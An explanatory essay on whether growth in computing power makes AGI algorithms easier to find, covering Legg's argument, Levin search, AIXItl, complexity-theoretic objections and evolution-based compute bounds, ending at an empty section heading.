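# Does more computing power make AGI algorithms easier to find?

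## What the claim says and what must be measured to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. To build one, people need an algorithm and a computer powerful enough to run it. Computers have improved for decades, and forecasters have long disagreed about whether this also makes the algorithm easier to find. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued that it does, because faster computers let people search larger spaces of programs and accept less efficient programs.

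Legg, then at University College London, made a short version of the argument in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a yearly review of predictions posted on 7 December 2009. After plotting the speed of the fastest computers over the previous fifty years, Legg concluded that computing power would probably no longer decide whether AGI was possible, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Legg wrote that more computing power still mattered because it provided "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms" and allowed those algorithms to be less efficient.

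The fuller wording comes second-hand from a commenter who quoted it beneath Stuart Armstrong's *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong. In that version, Legg holds that "more computer power makes solving the AGI design problem easier" and then gives two reasons. Powerful computers can search larger spaces of programs for good algorithms. The algorithms can also be less efficient, so "we are looking for an element in a larger subspace".

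A hypothetical example shows what "subspace" means here. Suppose a space of a million programs contains ten that would be AGI if a computer could run them. One runs on today's machines, and the other nine need machines a thousand times faster. A thousandfold improvement in hardware would raise the number of targets from one to ten, even if nobody searched any harder. We can call Legg's two effects "wider search" and "looser efficiency".

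### Spaces, candidates and density

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and a program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can run. The program space is the set of all programs that a given search could propose, and a candidate is one program that the search proposes and tests. The test is the scorer, called a fitness function in evolutionary search. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, another forum post, describes AGI design in the same way. Given a measure that rates programs by intelligence, designing an AGI becomes the optimization problem of finding a program that ranks high. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the first such measure, which adds up an agent's success over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. No computer can calculate it exactly, so a real search has to use a stand-in that is easier to compute, such as exam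 questions or games.

Density is the share of candidates in a space that would meet the goal within the compute allowed for running them. It depends on the space, so people who design a search can raise it by choosing the space well. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), which describes an automated search for machine-learning algorithms, notes that the designers of earlier searches had made their spaces "dense with good solutions", so the search method mattered less. AutoML-Zero's own space was much more general and harder to search. The "larger spaces" in Legg's argument therefore help only if they contain good algorithms that smaller ones lack. Even then, each success takes longer to find if good algorithms make up a smaller share of the larger space.

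Density also doesn't determine how hard a search is, as Legg had pointed out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed measuring the power of a mind by how small a target it can hit in how large a space. Legg objected that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find when the space is smooth and slopes towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or a deceptive one. The difficulty therefore depends on whether the search is blind, ignoring what earlier candidates showed, or guided, using earlier results or prior knowledge to choose the next candidates.

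In 2009 Legg expected much of the guidance to come from neuroscience. The brain appears to use temporal-difference learning, a method that learns from the gap between successive predictions of reward, and Legg took this as a hint that a workable AGI could use it too. In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that as such hints accumulate, the space known to contain a working design "contracts exponentially". For example, if each hint is true and independently rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten hints shrink the space 1,024-fold. That would help a blind search about as much as a thousandfold increase in computing power.

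### How much compute there is, and what it goes on

Researchers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations, and measure hardware speed in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse. Legg forecast that supercomputers would reach a speed of about 10^18 FLOP per second by 2020. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A machine that sustained 10^18 FLOP per second would need about sixteen years to complete the largest training runs of 2025.

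AI developers use training compute to produce a single model, experiment compute to try out ideas (including those that fail), and inference compute to run the finished system. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) breaks down the compute use of five leading developers into these categories. Experiments take a large share. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that a company wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to a long, expensive run.

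Legg's two effects draw on different parts of this budget. Wider search needs compute for experiments, while looser efficiency requirements depend on how much compute people have to train and run an algorithm once they find it. The best public figures cover training. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a newer New York Times figure about twice as large, nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 1.8×10^19 for the company's first GPT model in 2018. That is an increase of about fifty million times in eight years, or roughly ninefold a year, though OpenAI started from a small model.

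Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, or between 15 and 20 across the interval. The supply of hardware is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's trends page, updated in November 2026. The largest runs can outgrow the supply of chips only temporarily, by using a bigger share of the chips or lasting longer. A developer's total experiment compute is therefore a better guide to how far a search could reach than the growth of its largest run, which may overstate it.

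### The trivial claim and the useful one

A commenter on Armstrong's post quoting Legg called Legg's argument trivially true and asked what it gives us beyond knowing that we are closer to AGI than yesterday. The objection is fair on one reading of the argument. Let E(C) be the expected effort, in, say, researcher-years, needed to find an AGI algorithm when C FLOP are available. Researchers with ten times the compute could always leave nine tenths of it idle, so E(10C) cannot exceed E(C). This holds whatever AGI turns out to require, so it doesn't help forecasters.

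The claim is useful if it gives a value for k in E(10C) = E(C)/k, where E(C) is the effort needed to find an AGI algorithm with compute C. If k is 10, ten times the compute cuts the effort to a tenth, and hardware trends should dominate a forecast. If k is 1.01, Legg is still right, but more compute barely changes the forecast. Legg's two sentences are compatible with either value, and with a k that changes as compute grows.

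Even the trivial claim describes only what researchers could do with more compute, which may differ from what they actually do. Another commenter under Armstrong's post complained that too many programmers had stopped caring about efficiency because they expected the next generation of hardware to make up for it. Such habits could reduce the gain. Transformer reports a case in which a great deal of compute achieved less than one might expect. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had received, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. This is unproven, but it is a reminder that k has to be measured.

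### Armstrong's complaint about hardware forecasts

Legg was refining an argument with a long history. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set it out in steps and attributed versions of it to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. The first premise is that hardware will deliver cheap processing power beyond that of the human brain within a few decades. The second is that once such power is cheap, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually dispute the step from cheap hardware to software, as Sandberg noted in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk he and Shulman gave on the subject.

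Armstrong also criticized predictions that go from hardware to intelligence with little or no argument in between, which he collected under the heading "Moore's Law hence AI!" (Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). Vinge predicted in 1993, largely from the hardware trend, that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Eder reasoned in 1994 that the brain has a million times the raw power of a computer and that computers double in capacity every two years or so, so they would be as powerful as brains in about forty years. The arithmetic is right, since a million is about twenty doublings, but it gives a date only for the hardware. Armstrong objects that such predictors very rarely try to show why a computer with the memory or speed of a brain should cause an AI to emerge.

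Armstrong was slightly less critical of Moravec, who in 1977 had at least assumed that software would keep pace with hardware because big computers are great programming aids. Armstrong asked what common scale could be used to compare the two rates of progress. He wrote that forecasters who think software is important should try to model its progress.

Legg supplies a mechanism, which is part of what Armstrong found missing. If people find algorithms by trying candidates, and each trial uses compute, then cheaper compute should lead them to more algorithms. A commenter under the post argued that if hardware had stayed at 1970s levels, the most efficient human-level algorithms people could find would plausibly have been too demanding to use or even to experiment with. The same commenter observed that the brain, the only known example of human-level intelligence, has high hardware demands.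 This gives brain-equivalent hardware a more modest role than Eder gave it. Below some level of computing power, no AGI program can run, so the density of AGI programs is zero. If the estimate of the brain's power is right, a computer that matches the brain has passed that level, but the density may still be far too low for anyone to find one.

Legg does not supply the common scale, and an exchange in the same thread shows why a mechanism is a poor substitute for it. A defender of the hardware argument pointed to AIXItl, a theoretical design by Hutter that considers every program up to a set length and running time. Since such an algorithm already exists, the defender reasoned, some amount of hardware must be enough to make it work, and exponential growth will eventually provide it. This is the extreme case of looser efficiency, because it involves no search for a better algorithm. Another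 commenter replied that the computation needed for this kind of brute force grows combinatorially, so a few more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would make no difference, and the whole visible universe would probably not hold enough computing power. Both commenters accept that a threshold exists but disagree about its size, which the defender had not estimated.

### Routes from hardware to software

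Search is one of several ways better hardware can lead to better AI. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, 2012) lists four, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

| Route | What cheaper compute does | Is it search in Legg's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force methods | Makes a known but slow method practical | No; this is looser efficiency |
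| More experiments | Lets researchers test more candidates, or test them at larger scale | Yes |
| Larger datasets | Lets a known algorithm learn from more examples | No |
| More researchers | Draws people into the field, who propose candidates | Indirectly, through more and better proposals |

Chess is the familiar case of brute force. Faster machines examined more positions with methods that programmers already had, so chess doesn't show that compute finds algorithms. Larger datasets are harder to classify. Training a neural network is a guided search through the possible settings of the network's internal numbers, and each setting could be counted as a program. On that reading, nearly all of modern AI is search in Legg's sense, and the claim becomes hard to separate from the observation that bigger models perform better. The claim is more informative if a candidate is a learning algorithm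 or a system design, and a training run is part of testing one.

Sandberg reviewed the evidence for all these routes and found the link between hardware and AI performance "pretty weak, but not non-existent". Better hardware had brought striking improvements in chess, text processing, computer vision and the evolution of new algorithms, but software often brought bigger ones. Hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in intelligence. Sandberg wrote this two years before large neural networks trained on graphics chips began to win image-recognition contests, and the verdict on performance has held up poorly. Progress since then has come with both far more compute and new algorithms, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed.

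Sandberg's explanation for the weak link has held up better. Some research steps have to happen in sequence, because each experiment takes time to design and run, and the next one depends on its result. On this view, ten thousand people working for one year are unlikely to achieve more than a thousand people working for ten. If so, extra compute adds candidate algorithms only as fast as researchers can use the results.

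### The quantities a judge needs

To get from the trivial claim to the useful one, a judge needs four quantities, and a rough formula relates them:

expected successes = (C / c) × d × g

Here C is the experiment compute and c is the average compute needed to propose and score one candidate, so C/c is the number of candidates tested. The density is d. The quality of guidance, g, is how many times more likely a proposed candidate is to succeed than one drawn at random from the space.

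The compute needed to test each candidate can vary enormously. By the figures that Parekh relays, the compute that trained GPT-6 Astra would be enough to test one candidate at that scale or about fifty million at the scale of the first GPT. Small tests are useful only if they predict which algorithms will do well at large scale, so any figure for c should come with some account of how reliable the scorer is with that much compute.

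People know least about density. Nobody has sampled a space of programs and counted the AGIs in it, and the best-known attempt to bound the density starts from how much computation biological evolution used. Density also depends on how much compute each program may use when it runs. Programs that may run ten times longer are more likely to include a success, but if scoring a candidate means running it, each test also takes up to ten times as much compute. Searchers with ten times the compute can then test ten times as many candidates, or the same number with ten times the running time. A forecast that counts the full benefit of both Legg's wider search and his looser efficiency requirement therefore counts the same compute twice.

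Guidance is easier to measure, at least on small problems. Researchers can run a guided search and a random one through the same space and compare how often they succeed. The ratio of the guided search's success rate to the random one's can fall below one when the structure of the space misleads the guided search, as in Legg's example. The ratio can also rise with compute. A commenter under Armstrong's post suggested this as a third effect, in addition to Legg's two, because people can use what a search finds to build a better search that tests fewer useless candidates. In that case g grows with C, and a tenfold increase in compute yields more than ten times the successes.

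## Working out how much further extra compute lets a search reach

Nobody knows the density in the formula (C / c) × d × g, so we can't use it to calculate how much compute a search for AGI needs. We can still work out how much further a search gets when its compute grows. Ten times the compute lets an unguided search reach programs about three bits longer, while a well-guided search can reach programs ten times as long.

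### Running every program at once

The standard method of blind search comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Trying programs one at a time doesn't work, because some never stop running and no general test can pick those out in advance. Levin search avoids the problem by sharing out the running time among all programs, with less for the longer ones. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, describes a version with three steps:

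1. Give every program a probability, p. With nothing else to go on, a program of L bits gets p = 2^−L, the chance of writing it by tossing a coin L times.
2. Choose a small time limit, T, and run each program for at most T × p.
3. If no program solves the problem, double T and start again.

Suppose the answer is a 10-bit program that takes 100 steps to run and check. Its share of the time is 1/1,024, so it gets its 100 steps once T reaches 102,400. In general, an L-bit program that takes time t and gets a share p of the total succeeds once T reaches t/p, which is 2^L × t. Because T doubles each round, the last round can run longer than needed, and Solomonoff gives 2t/p as the upper limit. The earlier rounds can add nearly as much again, but these small factors hardly matter beside 2^L. A version that keeps all the programs running in parallel needs at most t/p but uses far more memory.

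If C is the available compute, setting C equal to 2^L × t and solving for L gives the longest program within reach:

L = log2(C / t)

Doubling C adds one bit to L, and multiplying C by ten adds log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. L grows this slowly because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs. Ten times the compute allows ten times as many tests, and extending the search by 3.3 bits uses all of them.

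In terms of Legg's two effects, doubling compute lets a search either test algorithms one bit longer or run each algorithm for twice as long, but not both.

### What a millionfold increase buys

A millionfold increase in compute lets the search reach programs log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, longer. Ordinary text uses eight bits per character, so this is two and a half more characters of code. A more compact encoding extends this a little. Solomonoff reports that a compression program shrank a file of Lisp code more than sixfold, but attributes much of the saving to long function names and guesses that the ratio would be two or three without them. At those ratios, 20 bits encode five to eight characters.

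The compute used in OpenAI's largest training runs has grown about fifty-million-fold since 2018, and the same growth would extend a search's reach by 26 bits. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, which adds about 2.3 bits a year, or one ordinary character every three and a half years.

The total reach is also small. Suppose someone ran Levin search for 10^27 operations, about as many as the largest known training run used. If running and checking the right program took a billion operations, the search could reach programs 60 bits long, or seven to eight characters. If testing a candidate properly meant training it for 10^24 operations, the same total would allow only a thousand tests, enough to cover 10 bits.

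Nobody knows the length of the shortest practical AGI program. A commenter under *Computation complexity of AGI design* thought a few hundred lines of C would be enough for the most general kind of agent if running time didn't matter. Two hundred lines of 30 characters, at Solomonoff's more hopeful compression ratio of three, come to 16,000 bits. There are 2^16,000 bit strings of that length, a number with more than 4,800 digits, and a millionfold increase in compute is equivalent to shortening that number by six digits.

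Under blind search, Legg's claim is true but almost useless to a forecaster. If the shortest workable program is equally likely to have any length between 1,000 and 11,000 bits, a tenfold increase in compute within that range raises the chance of reaching it by about one in 3,000.

### AIXItl and its guarantee

AIXItl, Hutter's time-bounded version of his ideal agent AIXI, uses blind search to choose its actions. At each step it runs every program of up to l bits for up to t operations and follows the one with the best predicted performance. There are roughly 2^l such programs, so a single action takes around t × 2^l operations. With programs of 100 bits and a billion operations for each, that is about 10^39 operations per action, a trillion times as many as the largest known training run used. AIXItl repeats this exponentially long search at every step, whereas Levin search only has to run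 once to find a program that people can then use with little compute.

Hutter proved that AIXItl performs at least as well as the provably best agent that stays within the limits t and l. A commenter under *Computation complexity of AGI design* concluded that the human brain must be a narrow intelligence, since AIXItl is provably smarter. But this comparison leaves out AIXItl's own computing time, which is about 2^l times the time t allowed to the other agents. The post's author replied similarly that AIXItl matches the brain only after a slowdown by a factor of 2 to the power of the length of a program that emulates the brain. The commenter disputed this factor but agreed that it was large.

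The guarantee also leaves out prior knowledge. Another commenter noted that if every candidate is equally likely to be right and failures give no information, no method can do better than trying them all, so the proof is close to a tautology. Real problems come with information. For example, an agent built with knowledge of the second law of thermodynamics has a head start over one that must discover it. A defender of AIXItl rejected the label "brute force" and called the algorithm a self-optimizing search. AIXItl does learn from experience which programs perform well, but it still runs all the others at every step, so the learning doesn't reduce the computation required.

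### When the scorer gives partial credit

Levin search uses only whether each candidate solves the problem. Many scorers give more information than that. Suppose a search is looking for one particular 100-bit program, and the scorer counts how many bits are right. The search can start from any 100-bit string, flip one bit at a time and keep every change that raises the score. This method, called hill-climbing, finds the program in about 100 tests. A less informative scorer might give credit only when a whole block of bits is right, so the search would have to try the possible settings of a block until the score rises.

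| What the scorer rewards | Most tests needed for 100 bits | Length within reach with ten times the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the complete program | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 | 103 bits |
| Each correct block of 20 bits | 5 × 2^20, about 5.2 million | 1,000 bits |
| Each correct block of 10 bits | 10 × 2^10, about 10,000 | 1,000 bits |
| Each correct bit | About 100 | 1,000 bits |

The compute needed still grows exponentially with block size, because the search gets no guidance within a block. Going from 10-bit to 20-bit blocks multiplies the compute by about 500, while making the whole program ten times longer multiplies it by only ten. For a guided search, the length of an AGI program may therefore matter much less than the longest stretch on the way to it in which the scorer gives no useful signal.

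The example is simpler than a real search because it has a single target, every test takes the same amount of compute and the scores are never misleading. With a deceptive scorer of the kind Legg described, a hill-climber can get stuck on a poor program because every small change lowers its score. The form of the program also matters. One wrong character can stop ordinary code from running, so a nearly correct program may score no better than nonsense. A small change to one of the numbers in a neural network usually changes the score only slightly, so the search can improve the network step by step.

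### Reusing solved problems

Solomonoff wanted to provide the missing signal by giving the machine a sequence of easier problems first. After each success, the machine updates the probabilities it uses to propose programs. In the simplest scheme, Laplace's rule, the probability of a symbol is proportional to one plus the number of times it has appeared in earlier solutions. Better schemes also consider the context in which each function was useful. Either way, the search needs less computation to propose the pieces of old solutions again.

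Suppose the 100-bit program consists of five 20-bit functions, each of which solves a simpler problem by itself. Finding them separately takes at most 5 × 2^20 tests, or about 5.2 million. If the machine then gives each function a three-bit name, a sequence of five names takes only 15 bits, and trying all such sequences adds about 33,000 tests. The search doesn't need partial credit on the final problem, because the simpler problems have already provided the feedback.

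Solomonoff measured the difficulty of each new problem by its "conceptual jump size", which is t/p for the solution the trainer has in mind, with p taken from the machine's current probabilities. This is an upper limit, since the machine may find a faster solution that the trainer didn't think of. A good training sequence keeps every jump small enough for the available hardware.

However, someone has to write the sequence. One of Solomonoff's two methods starts from a hard problem that people already know how to solve and breaks the solution into parts, which nobody can do for AGI. The other builds up from simple problems, so the trainer has to guess which skills will be useful. Solomonoff had worked mainly on elementary algebra. He thought his techniques were adequate for a true AGI, but he expected some jumps that trainers wouldn't know how to break into smaller steps, and he was prepared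 to program the missing functions by hand if necessary.

He also noticed that people are tempted to use parallel hardware to push a poorly trained machine through hard problems. Success of that kind, he wrote, is "more a tribute to progress in hardware design" than to any understanding of machine learning. He was complaining, but he described something close to what Legg hoped for, which is that hardware can make up for a missing insight. However, it does so only at the rate of blind search, where ten times the hardware makes up for 3.3 bits of insight.

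### Starting from better guesses

The search time t/p holds for any set of starting probabilities, known as a prior, including those not based on length alone. Solomonoff gives an example in which a program takes a millionth of a second to test and has a probability of 10^−16. Finding it takes 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. If a better prior halves the number of bits needed to describe the program, its probability rises to 10^−8 and the search takes 100 seconds. This makes the search a hundred million times faster, equivalent to about 27 doublings of hardware speed.

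A bad prior can slow a search just as dramatically, because it gives the right program almost no time. A searcher can limit this slowdown by spending half the time on programs that the prior favours and the other half on plain Levin search. In the worst case, the search then takes twice as long as plain Levin search alone, a slowdown of one bit.

Solomonoff thought it likely that no other technique with the same hardware and "equivalent education" could find a solution faster than Levin search. Even if he was right, that applies only to searches using a given prior, and his own example shows that improving the prior can help much more. Language models are the obvious candidates for a better prior today, because they have learned from a vast amount of human code what useful programs look like.

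More compute can also help improve the prior. One method Solomonoff considered for learning a prior, genetic programming, breeds new programs from earlier ones. It was very effective but very slow. Faster hardware makes slow methods like this practical, so a tenfold increase in compute can extend the search's reach by more than 3.3 bits. The mathematics of Levin search doesn't determine how quickly compute improves a prior, so the size of the extra gain has to be found by experiment.

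### Arguments that no realistic amount of compute is enough

Some theorists doubt that any guidance could be good enough. They draw on computational complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, written as P ≠ NP.

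*Computation complexity of AGI design* conjectures that finding the most intelligent program of a given length takes time exponential in that length. The support is mostly analogy. An AGI would be a "magic wand" that solves every problem people give it, and complexity theory tends to rule out such wands. Similarly, Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction behind AIXI, becomes computable if each hypothesis may run only for a time T, but is then slower by a factor of about T × 2^T. If the conjecture holds, people can't design AGI from scratch and will have to copy the hard part from the brain.

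The commenters found several gaps in the argument. The most damaging is that AGI only requires a program that is good enough, not the best program of its length, and simple heuristics often find good solutions to NP-hard problems. One commenter countered that for many such problems, even finding a good approximation is provably hard if P ≠ NP. This isn't true of all of them, and nobody has shown whether it is true of AGI design. The author conceded that the argument involved some handwaving, and that human-level AI might be feasible even if the computation needed does grow exponentially.

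The author also exempted narrow AI from the argument, and said that it failed at tasks that need creativity, such as proving mathematical theorems. However, Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of a 1979 conjecture about which mathematical expressions computers can evaluate efficiently. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, though proving it doesn't settle P ≠ NP itself. Some component of intelligence may still be out of reach of search, but creative mathematics is no longer a good example.

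Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who can draw unlimited, error-free examples of how people behave in different situations. The engineer may use any machine learning method, present or future, to look for a program no longer than a set limit. The program only has to pick a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and the method only has to succeed with some modest probability. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that a suitable program exists and that it may run quickly. They prove that, even under these conditions, no efficient method can solve the problem in general.

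The proof is by contradiction. It uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. In the puzzle, a computer draws inputs with yes-or-no labels. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to tell which. Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Someone could feed it the labelled inputs, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. A program that beat chance would point to the first case, and repeated failure would point to the second. This would solve an intractable puzzle efficiently, so the learning method can't exist.

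Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that attempts to scale up to situations of human complexity will consume astronomical resources, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". On that view, extra compute would barely help the search.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof is wrong about which examples the learner has to handle. It requires a learner that can handle any source of examples that a computer can sample efficiently, but Ingenia's learner only has to handle human behaviour, which is highly structured. A record of human chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess. The theorem shows only that no efficient method learns everything, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

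Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The same mathematics then "proves" that computers can't learn to classify the photographs, which they learned to do in 2012. It would also "prove" that no computer can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the error to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because the general class, known as SAT, is NP-hard. Some SAT puzzles, such as those with at most two variables in each condition, are easy.

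A repaired proof would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour. It would probably also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in preferences that make a learning method good at some problems and bad at others, which play the same role as Solomonoff's prior. One possible repair is to look for some part of human behaviour that nobody can learn to predict, such as messages a person encrypts with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that failing to predict this would be neither surprising nor interesting, and certainly wouldn't prevent AGI.

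This reply seems decisive against the theorem as a statement about AGI. It doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. The theorem is also about behaving like a human, which AGI as defined here doesn't require. A system can match people at nearly all cognitive tasks without behaving as they do, just as a chess program can win without choosing human moves. Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI systems to look human-like in loose tests and to fail rigorous ones. Such failures would be evidence about how closely the systems resemble people, and only indirect evidence about what they can do.

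### Hard in the worst case, easy in practice

Even a sound proof of NP-hardness would not tell a forecaster how much extra compute helps. The definition of "NP-hard" doesn't say that a problem needs exponential time, though people often read it that way. To argue that many of these problems do, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, in which each condition has at most three variables, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The new algorithms are of theoretical interest and don't make practical software faster, but they show that a problem can be NP-hard without taking exponential time.

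Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a more general reply. It mainly argues against the idea that complexity will keep AI systems from becoming much more capable than people, but most of its points apply equally to the search for an AGI algorithm. Complexity theorists usually prove results about exact answers to the worst cases, but people can often settle for an approximate answer, specialize in the cases that come up, or change the problem. Warehouse operators, for example, put markers on the floor so that robots don't have to find their way by sight.

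The travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, shows how wide the gap can be. It is NP-hard, and checking every route becomes impractical at a few dozen cities. Yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route within 0.05% of the optimum for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities.

Gwern also argues that an agent can overcome steep compute requirements with better-optimized code and thousands or millions of times more hardware. This argument is weaker, at least for algorithm search. If the compute needed grows with the square of the problem's size, a millionfold increase allows problems a thousand times larger. If the search is blind, the same increase extends its reach by 20 bits, as before.

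Cryptography is the main area where worst-case pessimism has held up in practice. This fits the account of scorers above, because ciphers are designed so that a nearly correct key reveals nothing, and an attacker can't tell whether a guess is close. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances now provide most of the benefits people once expected from a proof that P = NP, while the codes remain unbroken. For AGI, the question is whether finding a design is more like planning a route or guessing a key.

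### Applying the right cost to the right search

The usual mistake in these arguments is to assume that one kind of search needs as much compute as another. Sceptics do this when they use 2^L to estimate how much searching researchers would have to do, since researchers never propose programs at random. Evolution didn't either. It kept what worked and built on it, so 2 to the length of a genome is not an estimate of the computation it needed.

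Hill-climbing and neural-network training easily solve some problems whose scorers reward small improvements, but this doesn't show that the search for an AGI algorithm will be as easy. A test of general intelligence may give a score of zero to every candidate that lacks some crucial component. The scores would then give no guidance towards that component, even if they guided the rest of the search well.

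Where experiments are possible, people can run the same search on targets of increasing size and measure how the number of tests grows. If each additional bit multiplies the number of tests by a constant factor, the search is effectively blind, and ten times the compute adds a fixed number of bits to the size within reach. If each doubling of the size multiplies the number of tests by a constant factor, the growth is polynomial, and ten times the compute multiplies the size within reach, by about 3.2 if the number of tests grows with the square of the size.

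## Using biological evolution to bound the cost of the search

Natural selection is the only search we know of that has produced human-level intelligence. In less than a billion years, it turned animals with a handful of neurons into humans, without a plan or any understanding of how brains work. If people could repeat that search on a computer, the computing power it took would be an upper limit on the amount needed to find an AGI algorithm, since they could fall back on it if nothing better worked. The best-known estimate of this limit is about 10^41 FLOP, a hundred trillion times the computation used in the largest known training run. The limit holds only if evolution on Earth wasn't exceptionally lucky, which is hard to judge because we would find that intelligence had evolved here however unlikely it was.

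### Two arguments from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both used evolution to argue that people could build human-level AI within this century. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument. Both start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence and assume that this wasn't exceptionally hard for evolution.

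The next step in the argument from problem difficulty is that a problem evolution could solve can't be extremely hard for engineers, so they will probably solve it before long, by whatever method they like. Engineers have beaten evolution on other problems. Shulman gives the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission in his slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* But evolution had huge populations and many generations, while engineers have less time and fewer trials. Confidence in engineers' cleverness therefore has to rest on other evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom observe that anyone with enough of that evidence wouldn't need the evolutionary argument at all.

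The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces that judgement with an amount of compute. Its next step is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat natural selection's search on a human timescale. This version bears more directly on Legg's claim because, if it works, enough compute can make up for any missing insight into intelligence, and the remaining question is how much compute that takes.

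### Counting neurons

In the formula (C / c) × d × g, evolution's candidates are organisms. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. A blind search with 10^40 tests would cover programs up to about 133 bits long, but the human genome holds about six billion, so evolution's search must have been guided.

The number of creatures doesn't give the cost, because scoring the candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary algorithm. To score a simulated animal for intelligence, a computer would plausibly have to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons:

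1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, the total is 10^24. This is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Other animals, such as small crustaceans, birds and mammals, might raise the total tenfold, to 10^25. Humans barely matter here. Before agriculture there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.
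3. The simulation replays a billion years, longer than nervous systems have existed, in one year. It therefore runs a billion times faster than life.
4. The result is then multiplied by the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to replay evolution in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
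| Systems of neurons, without modelling each one | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3×10^41 to 3×10^42 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3×10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4×10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4×10^50 to 4×10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a mistake. Their least demanding model uses about one FLOP/s per neuron, so simulating 10^25 neurons at a billion times biological speed would take 10^34 FLOP/s. The 10^31 figure would require each neuron to use only a thousandth of a FLOP/s.

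The correction makes their conclusion slightly stronger. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 10^31 FLOP/s would have taken a century, reaching 10^34 about 120 years, and reaching 10^44 nearly 190.

The totals in the last column are these speeds multiplied by the roughly 3×10^7 seconds in a year. They don't depend on the one-year deadline, because a slower replay would take proportionally longer.

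### Cotra's evolution anchor

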